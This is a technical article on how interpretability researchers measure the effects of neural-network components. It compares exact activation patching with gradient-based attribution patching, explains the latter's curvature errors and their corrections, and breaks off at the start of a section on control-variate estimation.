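# Combining cheap gradient estimates with exact interventions to measure component effects in neural networks

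## What component effects are and the two ways to measure them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that explains what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Researchers in the field often need to find out how much each part contributes to some behaviour, such as recalling a fact or making a verb agree with its subject. They have two main ways to do this. They can alter one part while the network runs and record how the output changes, which gives a trustworthy answer but takes a separate run for every part. Or they can use derivatives to estimate the results of all those alterations at once, which is fast but sometimes badly wrong. Engineers who simulate airflow or climate have long faced a similar choice between a slow computation they trust and a fast one they trust less, and they have developed multi-fidelity methods that combine the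 two.

### Components, prompts and scores

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer adds to this vector. Attention heads carry information from one position to another, and blocks of artificial neurons (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs) transform each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for every token that could come next.

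A component is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on, and its activation is the number or vector it produces on a particular prompt. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) counts as components attention heads, whole MLP blocks, directions in the residual stream, connections between parts, and the features that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, learns to extract from the model's activations. The size of the measurement problem depends on how finely researchers divide the network. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers often study, has 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers), while a single layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons.

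A standard test case comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. They scored the output by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A logit difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

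To find the parts responsible, researchers compare this clean prompt with a contrasting prompt that differs in one relevant detail. Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated random ones. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, changed only the name in the second clause, so the Mary and John sentence ends with "Mary gave a drink to" and the right answer becomes "John". Because the rest of the prompt is the same, the many parts of the model that only process English in general, or predict that a name comes next, behave alike on both prompts. The logit difference removes more of these shared effects, since a component that raises both names equally doesn't change the score.

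### Activation patching

Activation patching measures a component's effect by substitution:

1. Run the contrasting prompt and store the component's activation.
2. Run the clean prompt and record the score.
3. Run the clean prompt again, overwrite that one activation with the stored value, let all later layers recompute, and record the new score.

The effect of component $i$ on prompt $p$ is the change in score,

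$$\Delta_{pi} = F_p(\text{patched}_i) - F_p(\text{clean}).$$

If the clean score is 3.5 and patching a head lowers it to 2.3, that head's effect is −1.2. Effects can also be positive. Wang and colleagues patched only the direct route from a head to the output and found three heads in the late layers whose replacement lowered the score sharply and two whose replacement raised it, so those two normally push against the right answer.

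Some researchers, including Nanda, also patch in the opposite direction, putting clean activations into the contrasting run. The two directions can give different results. If two components do the same job, replacing the activations of one in the clean run may barely change the output, while restoring either one in the contrasting run may be enough to recover the right answer. A measured effect therefore depends on the pair of prompts, the direction and the score as well as the component, and researchers disagree about what it reveals about the underlying mechanism. Patching still measures exactly how the substitution changes the output, because the real network is run with the substitution in place.

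### Attribution patching

Nanda introduced attribution patching in a write-up of an unfinished project begun at Anthropic, and gave much of the credit to the interpretability team there. The idea of approximating an intervention with a derivative is older. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) traces it to papers by Figurnov and colleagues in 2016 and Molchanov and colleagues in 2017.

Suppose that instead of replacing an activation outright, a researcher moves it a fraction $s$ of the way from its clean value $a_i$ to its contrasting value $a_i'$. Call the resulting score $f(s)$. Activation patching compares the two ends, $f(1) - f(0)$. Attribution patching takes the slope at the clean end and assumes that it holds all the way:

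$$g_{pi} = f'(0) = \nabla_{a_i} F_p \cdot (a_i' - a_i).$$

The estimate multiplies the change in each number in the activation by the gradient of the score with respect to that number, then adds up the products. It is exact when $f$ is a straight line, but it doesn't account for curvature. For the invented curve $f(s) = 3.5 - 0.4s - 0.8s^2$, the true effect is −1.2 and the slope at zero is −0.4, so the estimate is a third of the true effect.

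Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, call the exact effect minus the estimate the residual, $e_{pi} = \Delta_{pi} - g_{pi}$, which is −0.8 here. Zhang and Wang (2026) report in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that most of the residual arises in the layers downstream of the patch. In Nanda's tests on the indirect-object task, the estimates tracked the exact effects well for the outputs of attention heads but poorly for the whole residual stream, which is a much larger activation to patch. Nanda recommended using attribution patching to generate hypotheses and then checking them with slower methods.

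Attribution patching takes less computation because it uses backpropagation, the algorithm that trains neural networks. A single backward pass through the network gives the derivative of one output score with respect to every intermediate number. Attribution patching uses the derivatives for the activations, rather than those for the weights, which are used in training. Estimating each component's effect then takes only a multiplication and a sum.

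### What each method costs

For each prompt pair, attribution patching takes two forward passes, one per prompt, and one backward pass. Nanda puts the compute for a backward pass at about twice that of a forward pass, so the total is equivalent to roughly four forward passes, regardless of the number of components. Activation patching takes one forward pass per component for each pair.

For 10,000 components and 1,000 prompts, exact patching takes ten million patched runs plus 2,000 unpatched ones. Attribution patching takes the equivalent of about 4,000 forward passes, 2,500 times fewer. Adding prompts increases the compute for both methods by the same factor, but dividing the model into finer components increases it only for exact patching. In Nanda's example, patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads separately at each of 100 token positions takes 120,000 runs, while attribution patching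 takes the equivalent of four, 30,000 times fewer. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind.

The gap in measured running time is smaller than the number of passes suggests, but it is still large for every layer and prompt. On the Gemma layers with 14,336 neurons, Zhang and colleagues measured between 53 and 125 seconds per layer for exhaustive activation patching, depending on the task, and a little under 0.3 seconds for attribution patching. Exhaustive patching therefore took roughly 190 to 430 times as long, compared with the factor of about 3,600 expected from counting passes. The difference is presumably partly because a graphics processor handles many patched runs in one batch, and a patch in a middle layer requires recomputing only the layers above it.

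The obvious compromise is to measure only some of the effects exactly. One per cent of the ten million runs is 100,000, which takes 25 times as much compute as all the gradients together. Those runs could cover every component on ten prompts, a hundred components on every prompt, or a scattered set of component-prompt pairs. The best choice depends on what the researcher wants to know.

### Three targets

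The exact effects form a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each component. Attribution patching approximates every cell, and each exact run replaces one approximation with the true value. Researchers use such tables to answer three different questions, and a method that does well on one can do badly on another.

**The average effect over prompts** is the mean of a column, $\mu_i = \mathbb{E}_p[\Delta_{pi}]$. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that most research on circuits (subnetworks responsible for a behaviour) aims at this quantity, usually without saying so or reporting its uncertainty. It can be estimated from a random sample of prompts, with a standard error that shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Méloux and colleagues computed exact effects for the connections between components in GPT-2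 small and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. In that case, 100 random prompts give a standard error of about 5% of the mean. When the effects are estimated from gradients, averaging cancels residuals that change sign from prompt to prompt, but it does not remove a residual that has the same sign on every prompt, however many prompts are used.

A component's measured contribution also depends on how its effects are averaged over prompts. Kramár and colleagues define the contribution as the absolute value of the mean effect, but their gradient estimate averages the absolute values of the estimated effects on individual prompts, so that positive and negative estimates don't cancel. If a head adds 1 to the score on half the prompts and subtracts 1 on the rest, its contribution is 0 under the definition and 1 under the averaging rule.

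**The effect on one prompt** is a single cell. A researcher who wants to know why a model gave one particular answer needs this number, and the mean of the column may be a poor guide to it. Errors don't average out in a single cell, so the researcher needs a prediction interval to show the likely size of the error, rather than the standard error used for the average.

The best correction can also depend on whether the goal is accurate individual estimates or an accurate average. Suppose five gradient estimates have residuals of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5. Adding the mean residual, 1, to every estimate makes their total exactly right, but it makes four exact estimates wrong and raises the summed absolute error from 5 to 8. Adding the median, 0, keeps the summed absolute error at 5, the lowest any common shift can achieve, but leaves the average off by 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore use medians to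 correct estimates on a single prompt and means to correct averages.

**The set of components with large effects** is a list of columns, usually ranked by average effect, though the cells of a single row can be ranked too. Accuracy matters mainly near the cut-off. Estimating 4 for a head whose effect is 3 does no harm if every other head is below 1, but a small error that swaps the tenth and eleventh components changes a top-ten list. Kramár and colleagues propose running activation patching on the components with the largest gradient estimates, a step they call verification. This identifies components that only looked important, but it may never reach a component whose estimate is wrongly near zero, because that component is ranked near the bottom.

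Selected sets are also fragile. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 resampled versions of their datasets, searched each for a circuit using gradient-based estimates, and compared the results with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56 across models and tasks, which for two circuits of 20 connections each means about 14 in common. Some of this instability comes from the gradient estimates and some from real variation between prompts, and the index alone cannot separate the two. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, distinguish this resampling variance from the fluctuation that appears when a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour well over a whole population of prompts but badly on individual ones. They consider the latter a largely harmless artefact of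 how circuits are usually scored.

A method can improve on one target and do worse on another. Zhang and colleagues tested a procedure for choosing which heads to patch exactly in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. In one setting on the indirect-object task, it cut the average error per prompt by 11% relative to verifying the largest estimates, but its recall of the ten heads with the largest effects fell from 99.2% to 97.0%. A researcher who reported only the error would have missed this small drop.

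### Where the uncertainty comes from

Repeating an exact measurement of an effect on a fixed prompt gives almost the same value each time. The model computes its logits through a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, and the score is calculated from those logits before any random choice of the next word. When Zhang and colleagues repeated a portion of their exact measurements in all six combinations of model and task, they got identical values.

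The small amount of noise comes from rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the individual routines in a language model's forward pass are deterministic, but people who query a model on a shared server can still see results vary. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) traced such differences to batch size and to the number and type of processors. The differences were substantial in the 16-bit format BF16 and close to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

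In one of Yuan and colleagues' BF16 examples, one run gave the words "know" and "have" probabilities of 49.75% and 43.91%, while another run on the same text gave both about 46.6%. The logit difference between the two words was therefore 0.12 in the first run and zero in the second. They picked a case where the outputs had diverged, so typical discrepancies are probably smaller, but noise of that size would hide a component with a true effect of 0.02. Running the clean and patched prompts in 32-bit precision with the same batch size removes most of this noise.

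Repeating an exact run therefore adds almost no information, and every run should go to a new cell of the table. The uncertainty about an effect comes from the cells that nobody has measured, and how much remains depends on which prompts the claim covers. Suppose the standard deviation of a component's effect across prompts is half its mean. Exact effects on 100 prompts chosen at random from a fixed 1,000 then give the average over those 1,000 with a standard error of 4.7% of the mean. Measuring all 1,000 reduces that error to zero, but the estimate for the wider population they came from still has a standard error of 1.6%, because most of that population's prompts remain unmeasured.

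### Fidelity

The two kinds of measurement differ in what engineers call fidelity, which is how closely a model follows the most trusted one available. For example, a simulation can predict the lift of a wing by dividing the surrounding air into a grid of cells and solving the equations of flow on it. Fine and coarse grids both compute lift, but a fine grid captures small swirls of air and may take days to run, while a coarse grid blurs them and finishes quickly.

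Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger (2018), in *Survey of Multifidelity Methods in Uncertainty Propagation, Inference, and Optimization*, define a high-fidelity model as one that estimates an output as accurately as the task requires, and a low-fidelity model as one that estimates the same output less accurately, typically with less computation. Low-fidelity models can come from using coarse grids or from dropping the nonlinear terms in the equations, which is common in aerodynamic and structural analysis. Dropping the nonlinear terms is the approach most similar to attribution patching, which treats the network as linear around the clean prompt. Replacing the high-fidelity model entirely saves the most computation, but the accuracy of the final answer is then usually unknown. Multi-fidelity methods rely mostly on low-fidelity models and keep returning to the high-fidelity model to ensure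 that the result is accurate.

Activation patching is the high-fidelity measurement in this scheme, and attribution patching is the low-fidelity one. These labels make sense only if the researcher wants to know the effect of the full substitution. Erramilli points out that a gradient exactly measures the effect of a very small change, and is an approximation only when someone uses it to predict the effect of a large one.

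In engineering, a coarse simulation has to run again for each new wing, whereas a single gradient computation covers every component on a prompt. With 10,000 components, a researcher can usually fill the entire table with gradient estimates before the first exact run. The main limit is how many cells the researcher can measure exactly.

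## Where gradient estimates go wrong

Gradient estimates are usually close to the exact effects, but they can be far off for the components that matter most. Zhang and Wang tested Pythia-410M, a small open model, on prompts that ask for facts. The median error across attention heads was 4%. On the five heads with the largest exact effects, the average error was 69% of the range of exact effects. As a share of those heads' own effects, it would be even larger. Error is also concentrated in a few components. In a GPT-2 test by Zhang and colleagues, four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

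### The residual as curvature

With $f(s)$ again standing for the score after a fraction $s$ of the patch, Taylor's theorem gives the residual exactly:

$$e = f(1) - f(0) - f'(0) = \int_0^1 (1-s)\, f''(s)\, ds.$$

The second derivative $f''$, or curvature, is the rate at which the slope changes. The integral adds up the curvature along the path, giving more weight to the clean end because an early change in slope affects more of the path. If the curvature is constant, the residual is half of it. The invented curve from earlier, $f(s) = 3.5 - 0.4s - 0.8s^2$, has a curvature of −1.6 everywhere, so its residual is −0.8.

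An activation is usually a vector, so write $\delta = a' - a$ for the patch and $H$ for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the numbers in the activation. Then

$$e = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \Phi(\delta), \qquad |\Phi(\delta)| \le \tfrac{1}{6} L_3 \|\delta\|^3,$$

where the constant $L_3$ limits how fast the Hessian changes along the path. Halving the patch halves the gradient estimate, but it divides the curvature term by four and the bound on the remainder $\Phi$ by eight. Small patches are therefore safe. Researchers rarely get to choose the size, though, because the contrasting prompt fixes it.

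*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) reports an early example of large residuals. It compares estimated and exact effects for the connections between components in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). The best-fit line had a slope of 0.531, from which the paper concludes that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. For one badly overestimated connection, changing the activation gradually made the score rise quickly at first and then level off, so extrapolating from the initial slope overstated the effect.

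The factor of two probably reflects scatter more than a general tendency to double every effect. An $R^2$ of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, which gives a least-squares line a slope of about 0.53 when the two sets of numbers have nearly the same spread. Despite the scatter, ranking connections by their estimates recovered known circuits better than ACDC, a slower method based on activation patching, on two of three tasks.

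### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues looked for false negatives, meaning components with a large exact effect and a small estimate. They found two common causes.

The first failure occurs when attention is saturated. At each position, an attention head computes a query and compares it with the keys at that position and earlier ones, giving each key a score. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, its weight is an S-shaped function of its score, almost flat at both ends. Suppose a key's score is 8 above the level that would give it a weight of 0.5, so its weight is 0.9997. If patching the key lowers its score by 8, the weight falls to 0.5, a change of about −0.5. The slope at the starting point is only 0.00034, so the linear estimate of the change is 0.00034 × −8 ≈ −0.0027, nearly 190 times too small.

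AtP*, Kramár and colleagues' improved version of attribution patching, computes the change in attention weights exactly. For a query, it combines the contrasting query with the clean keys, recalculates the attention weights, and multiplies the change in each weight by the gradient of the score with respect to that weight. Keys are handled the same way but need more bookkeeping, because one key affects the weights at every later position. The linear approximation then starts after the softmax. In the Pythia-12B example they plotted, this change accounted for most of the improvement among attention components.

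The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output, through the residual stream, and its indirect effect, through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the total is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

AtP* addresses this cancellation with a procedure called GradDrop. For each layer in turn, it sets the gradient through that layer's output to zero and recomputes all the estimates. Dropping a layer that carries part of the indirect effect breaks the cancellation. GradDrop then averages the absolute values of the estimates, scaled up slightly because a component's estimate is zero when its own layer is dropped. Taking absolute values discards the sign, so the result can rank components but can't estimate a signed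 average effect.

As evidence for this explanation, Kramár and colleagues divided the direct effect by the total effect, a ratio that is high when the direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. For the three worst false negatives that GradDrop repaired among MLP neurons, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 for components that have a direct effect. The first two fit the explanation well. The third component had no direct effect, so its false negative must have had another cause, perhaps two indirect effects that cancelled out. Kramár and colleagues also devised a statistical check for components that AtP* still misses.

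### Local and downstream curvature

The repairs in AtP* target two particular problems. Zhang and Wang's more general finding is that most of the residual arises downstream of the patch, and their main evidence comes from MLP neurons. A neuron computes a pre-activation $z$ and passes it through a curved activation function $\phi$ to produce its output $a = \phi(z)$. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of $\phi$ alone with the curvature of the whole map from $z$ to the final score. In three models, the whole-network curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. A correction based on $\phi''$ alone produced errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

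The chain rule explains part of this mismatch:

$$\frac{d^2F}{dz^2} = F'(a)\,\phi''(z) + F''(a)\,\phi'(z)^2.$$

The first term is the activation function's curvature multiplied by the score's sensitivity to the neuron's output. The second comes from the later layers. Zhang and Wang write the local correction with $\phi''(z)$ but without the factor $F'(a)$, so it would have the wrong scale even if every later layer were linear.

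Another of their results suggests that the activation function causes much of the error in gradient estimates for neurons. In GPT-2 and Pythia, replacing a neuron's value just before the activation function has the same effect on the network as replacing it just after. Yet in Pythia-410M the median error of the gradient estimate was 35% before the function and 4% after it, though the two medians come from different numbers of neurons. The two estimates differ only in whether the linear approximation includes the activation function. A researcher can avoid most of this error by working with the neuron's output, just as AtP* avoids approximating the softmax.

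The conclusion about the downstream network is better supported for attention heads. A head's output goes through a linear projection into the residual stream, so all the curvature arises later. In a 20-prompt comparison on Pythia-410M's heads, attribution patching had a median error of 4.4%, AtP* 2.9%, and a correction based on whole-network curvature 1.0%. This comparison does little to test AtP*'s main strength, its softmax repair for queries and keys, because Zhang and Wang patched head outputs.

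### Correcting for curvature

The obvious correction adds the missing second-order term to the gradient estimate:

$$\hat\Delta = g + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta.$$

For a residual-stream vector of 768 numbers, as in GPT-2 small, $H$ has almost 590,000 entries. Zhang and Wang avoid forming it by using a Hessian-vector product. They compute the gradient, take its dot product with $\delta$, and differentiate the result. This yields $H\delta$, and a second dot product with $\delta$ gives the number they need, $\delta^\top H\delta$.

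There is also a batched version that handles all components in two backward passes. Differentiating all the patches together gives component $i$ the term $\delta_i^\top \sum_j H_{ij}\delta_j$, which includes interactions between its patch and every other patch. Activation patching changes one component at a time, so the matching term is only $\delta_i^\top H_{ii}\delta_i$. Isolating that term requires separate passes for each component, which take more computation than measuring the component's effect exactly with a single forward pass.

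A correction computed at the starting point works only if the curvature there is representative of the rest of the path. In the saturated-attention example, the curve is so flat at the start that the one-step correction only changes the estimate from −0.0027 to −0.0134, which is still less than 3% of the true change. A correction can also overshoot. For the invented curve $f(s) = 1 - e^{-3s}$, the true effect is 0.95, the gradient estimate is 3, and the corrected estimate is −1.5, so the correction increases the error and gives the wrong sign.

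The multi-step version divides the patch into $K$ equal parts and computes a new gradient and curvature at the start of each. The error bound is proportional to $1/K^2$, so five steps make it 25 times smaller. With five steps, the saturated-attention estimate is −0.476, about 95% of the true change, and the exponential-curve estimate is 0.88.

Zhang and Wang tested these corrections on 14 combinations of model and task, using the top-five error from the start of this section. Besides the indirect-object task and factual prompts, they used a greater-than task, in which the model completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should prefer later years. The table gives seven of the results as percentages, with a dash where they reported no value.

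| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, greater-than | 7.4 | 0.6 | – | – |
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
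| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

The one-step correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 cases. In the other case, Pythia-410M on the indirect-object task, it more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this increase to patches too large for a single expansion. Using five steps brought the error in that case below its original level and removed 82% of the error on Llama-3.1-8B.

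Integrated gradients, the older method in the last column, averages the gradient at several points along the path and multiplies the average by the patch. With enough points it should recover the exact effect, because the integral of $f'$ from 0 to 1 is $f(1) - f(0)$. With equal numbers of backward passes, the five-step correction and integrated gradients were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and the five-step correction did better on the other two.

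On the factual prompts, every correction, including integrated gradients, left most of the error. On Pythia-410M's indirect-object task, increasing the number of points along the path from 10 to 35 changed the error of integrated gradients from 17.3% to 18.5%. If too few points were the main problem, the error should have fallen. Some other difference between the estimates and the exact measurements must account for most of the remaining error. Until someone identifies it, the corrected estimates for these cases need exact checks as much as the uncorrected ones do.

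Better estimates gave somewhat better lists of important heads. On the greater-than task with GPT-2, attribution patching recovered 70% of the true top five heads, and five-step correction recovered 83%. For the top 20, the improvement was smaller, from 49% to 54%. One-step correction hardly changed the rank correlation over all heads, so the gains come mostly from heads near the cut-off.

### A reliability score

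The size of the second-order correction relative to the estimate also indicates how far to trust the estimate. Zhang and Wang define the reliability score as

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2|g|}.$$

A low score means a trustworthy estimate, and a score near 1 means that curvature could change the estimate's size or sign. The score approximates the relative error $|e|/|g|$, with a bound on the discrepancy:

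$$\left|\frac{|e|}{|g|} - \tilde R\right| \le \alpha \tilde R, \qquad \alpha = \frac{L_3\|\delta\|^3}{3\,|\delta^\top H\delta|}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.2, for example, the error is at most 20% of the score. $L_3$ is unknown, so Zhang and Wang estimated it from the Hessian at three points on each path, which can only underestimate it. The resulting bound on the remainder held for 82% of component-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B, so it is useful but not guaranteed to hold.

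When the remainder is large, the score can flag a poor estimate but understate its error. In GPT-2, head 11 in layer 4 helps to detect repeated names in the indirect-object task. Its exact effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of 144, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The score was 1.32, well above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang recommend, so a researcher would have known to check this head. But the actual error was 3.4 times the original estimate, so the remainder was larger than the curvature term that the score captures.

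A broader test measured how well the score detected estimates with a relative error above 50% among 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. The overall AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad estimate has a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, was 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a threshold of 0.3, the score detected 89% of the bad estimates, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad.

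Zhang and Wang divided components into quartiles, either by the size of the patch or by the size of the exact effect. In every model they tested, the AUC exceeded 0.97 in all but the lowest quartile. The lowest quartile is probably an exception because both the score and the relative error divide by a quantity close to zero when the patch barely changes a component or the component has almost no effect. Rounding and tiny higher-order terms can then determine which estimates count as failures. The pooled AUC also compares components from different quartiles, whose scores may not be on the same scale.

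Gradient estimates that fail in the lowest quartile of effect size have little effect on a list of important components, but a researcher can't identify that quartile without exact measurements. Patch size is more useful in practice for predicting where estimates will fail, because it can be calculated from the two forward passes before any exact patching.

Calculating a component's score already gives the one-step correction, because both use $\delta^\top H\delta$. The score is therefore most useful for choosing which components need a method that takes more compute, such as a multi-step correction or an exact run.

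### Relevance-based variants

Relevance patching (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, *RelP*, 2025) replaces the gradient with a signal from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), this changes only the backward pass.

Relevance patching simplifies the most nonlinear steps by treating part of each as a constant. Normalisation layers divide the residual-stream vector by a measure of its size, and relevance patching holds this divisor constant. GELU multiplies its input $x$ by a factor $\Phi(x)$ between 0 and 1, and relevance patching holds that factor constant too. The slope it uses for GELU is then $\Phi(x)$, which is the slope of the line from the origin to the current point, whereas the ordinary gradient is the slope of the tangent at that point. For a patch that sets $x$ to zero, the line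 from the origin gives the exact change in GELU's output.

Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and relevance patching with activation patching on 100 indirect-object prompts in eight models. For MLP block outputs, using relevance patching instead of attribution patching raised the correlation with the exact effects from 0.195 to 0.992 in GPT-2 small and from 0.006 to 0.956 in GPT-2 large. For the residual stream in GPT-2 small, the correlation rose from 0.753 to 0.968. Attention outputs had less room for improvement, and in GPT-2 small their correlation fell slightly, from 0.979 to 0.962. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, relevance patching was better for all three types of component, but its correlations were only 0.55 to 0.62.

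These correlations measure whether the estimates rise and fall with the exact effects, so estimates that are all half the right size would still have a correlation of 1. Relevance patching also has no step count that can be increased to make its estimates converge on the exact effects, but it takes no more passes than attribution patching.

### Scores with almost no slope

Some failures come from the choice of score. Syed and colleagues point out that attribution patching can't work if the score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the unpatched model, which measures how much the output probabilities have changed. This divergence is zero before the patch and can't be negative, so it starts at a minimum, where its gradient is zero. Attribution patching therefore estimates every component's effect as zero, however large the effect actually is.

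A milder form of this problem may explain a result in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026). McCann trained a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters to track nested brackets, using five random seeds, and measured how much the loss changed when each of ten components was replaced by its average activation. Across the five seeds, the correlations between gradient estimates and measured effects were −0.218, −0.194, −0.632, 0.110 and 0.585. Integrated gradients with 32 points gave correlations above 0.9995 on every seed.

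The negative correlations on three seeds are weaker evidence than they look. With only ten components, a correlation must be about 0.63 in size to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, and only one of the five is even borderline. It is safer to conclude that the gradients carried little information, which is itself a serious failure.

McCann's explanation is that a trained model is near a minimum of the loss, where gradients are small and noisy. Training pushes the average gradient with respect to the weights towards zero, but that doesn't necessarily make the gradients with respect to activations small. This model, however, had almost perfect accuracy, so its loss was close to zero on most inputs and small changes to an activation could hardly affect the loss. In Pythia-70M, whose loss is far from zero, McCann found a correlation of 0.05 for gradients and 0.98 for integrated gradients.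 That test replaced six entire layers one at a time, and the size of the patches probably explains the low correlation for gradients better.

The logit difference has no built-in minimum at the clean run, so it avoids the worst of this problem. Even with an ordinary score, the reliability of gradient estimates can vary between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares activation patching with attribution patching in models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In one of these models, π0.5, the correlation between the two methods was only 0.089. For changes to direction words in the instruction, activation patching gave a negative effect in the layers examined, but attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any type of change.

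### Whether finer components are easier to estimate

Gradient estimates should be more accurate for smaller components, because each patch moves the network less and the error from curvature shrinks faster than the effect itself. Consistent with this, Zhang and Wang found median errors in Pythia-410M of 45% for the whole residual stream and 4% for single attention heads. But the error was 35% for neurons before their activation function, although each of those patches changes only one number. The error from a nonlinearity immediately after the patch can outweigh the benefit of a smaller component.

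Gradient estimates look much more accurate for sparse autoencoder features. Zhang and Wang estimated the effects of about 2,500 features in each of two GPT-2 layers, and the correlations with exact patching were 0.9999 and 0.9996. These correlations are hard to compare with the median errors for heads and neurons, because a few large effects can keep a correlation near 1 even when many small effects have large relative errors.

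Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, removed single features in four models and checked whether the gradient predicted the direction of the change. It did so in 91% to 97% of cases with a nonzero effect, depending on the model. This is encouraging for a researcher who wants to know which features help and which hurt, but agreement on direction doesn't measure how accurate the estimated effect sizes were.

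They also added multiples of a feature's direction to the residual stream and found that the error grew with the size of the step. For very small steps, the estimates were almost exact. With a step equal to the feature's highest observed activation, the measured response per unit of step differed from the estimate by more than half the estimate for 4% to 24% of features in their main selection. At five times that size, the share was 65% to 74%. These figures understate the gradient's error for a patch, because Guo and colleagues averaged the responses to steps in opposite directions, which cancels the second-order term. A patch goes in only one direction, so its second-order error remains.

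Dividing components more finely also creates more candidates, and the largest estimates among many candidates tend to include the largest overestimates. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, treated each number in an attention head's output as a neuron and looked for neurons that would make Llama 3.2 translate English words into French. They changed a sample of the 16 neurons with the highest predicted benefit, one at a time. Some changes lowered the correct word's score, and the response often curved as the change grew larger.

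These predictions already used relevance-modified gradients. In a separate test across three models and two groups of tasks, selecting 64 neurons with modified gradients gave an average accuracy of about 67%, compared with 64% for ordinary gradients. Modified gradients did better in only three of the six combinations of model and task group. Repeatedly refining the set with the chosen changes in place raised the average to about 92%.

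## Correcting an average effect with a few exact measurements

Exact measurements on a small random sample of prompts can remove the bias that remains after averaging gradient estimates over many prompts. The gradient estimates in turn make the exact average more precise, because they show whether the sampled prompts were typical. Statisticians call an easily computed quantity used this way a control variate.

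### The estimator

Take one component. A researcher has gradient estimates $g_p$ for it on $N$ prompts, picks $n$ of those prompts at random, and measures the exact effect $\Delta_p$ on each. Write $\bar\Delta_n$ for the exact mean on the $n$ prompts, $\bar g_n$ for the gradient mean on the same prompts, and $\bar g_N$ for the gradient mean on all $N$. The estimate of the average effect is

$$\hat\mu = \bar\Delta_n + \beta\,(\bar g_N - \bar g_n),$$

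where $\beta$ is a coefficient that the researcher chooses.

Suppose the exact effect of a head averages −1.10 on 200 prompts. The gradient estimates average −0.60 on those 200 but −0.50 on all 10,000, so the head matters more than usual on the sampled prompts. Correcting for this with $\beta = 0.8$ gives an average effect of −1.10 + 0.8 × 0.10 = −1.02.

The gradients in this example are only about half the size of the exact effects, but this does not bias the estimate. If every gradient estimate were too high by 0.3, both gradient means would rise by 0.3 and their difference would stay the same. More generally, the mean of a random sample has the same expected value as the mean of the full set, so the bracketed difference averages zero over repeated samples, and the estimate is unbiased for any $\beta$ fixed in advance.

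With $\beta = 1$, the terms rearrange into the gradient mean on all prompts plus the mean residual on the measured ones:

$$\hat\mu = \bar g_N + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p \in \text{sample}} (\Delta_p - g_p).$$

*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) gives the one-line proof for surveys that combine human answers with AI predictions, which in the notation here is $\mathbb{E}[g] + \mathbb{E}[\Delta - g] = \mathbb{E}[\Delta]$. The mean residual $\mathbb{E}[\Delta - g]$ cancels the average error of the gradient estimates, however large that error is.

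### How much the gradients help

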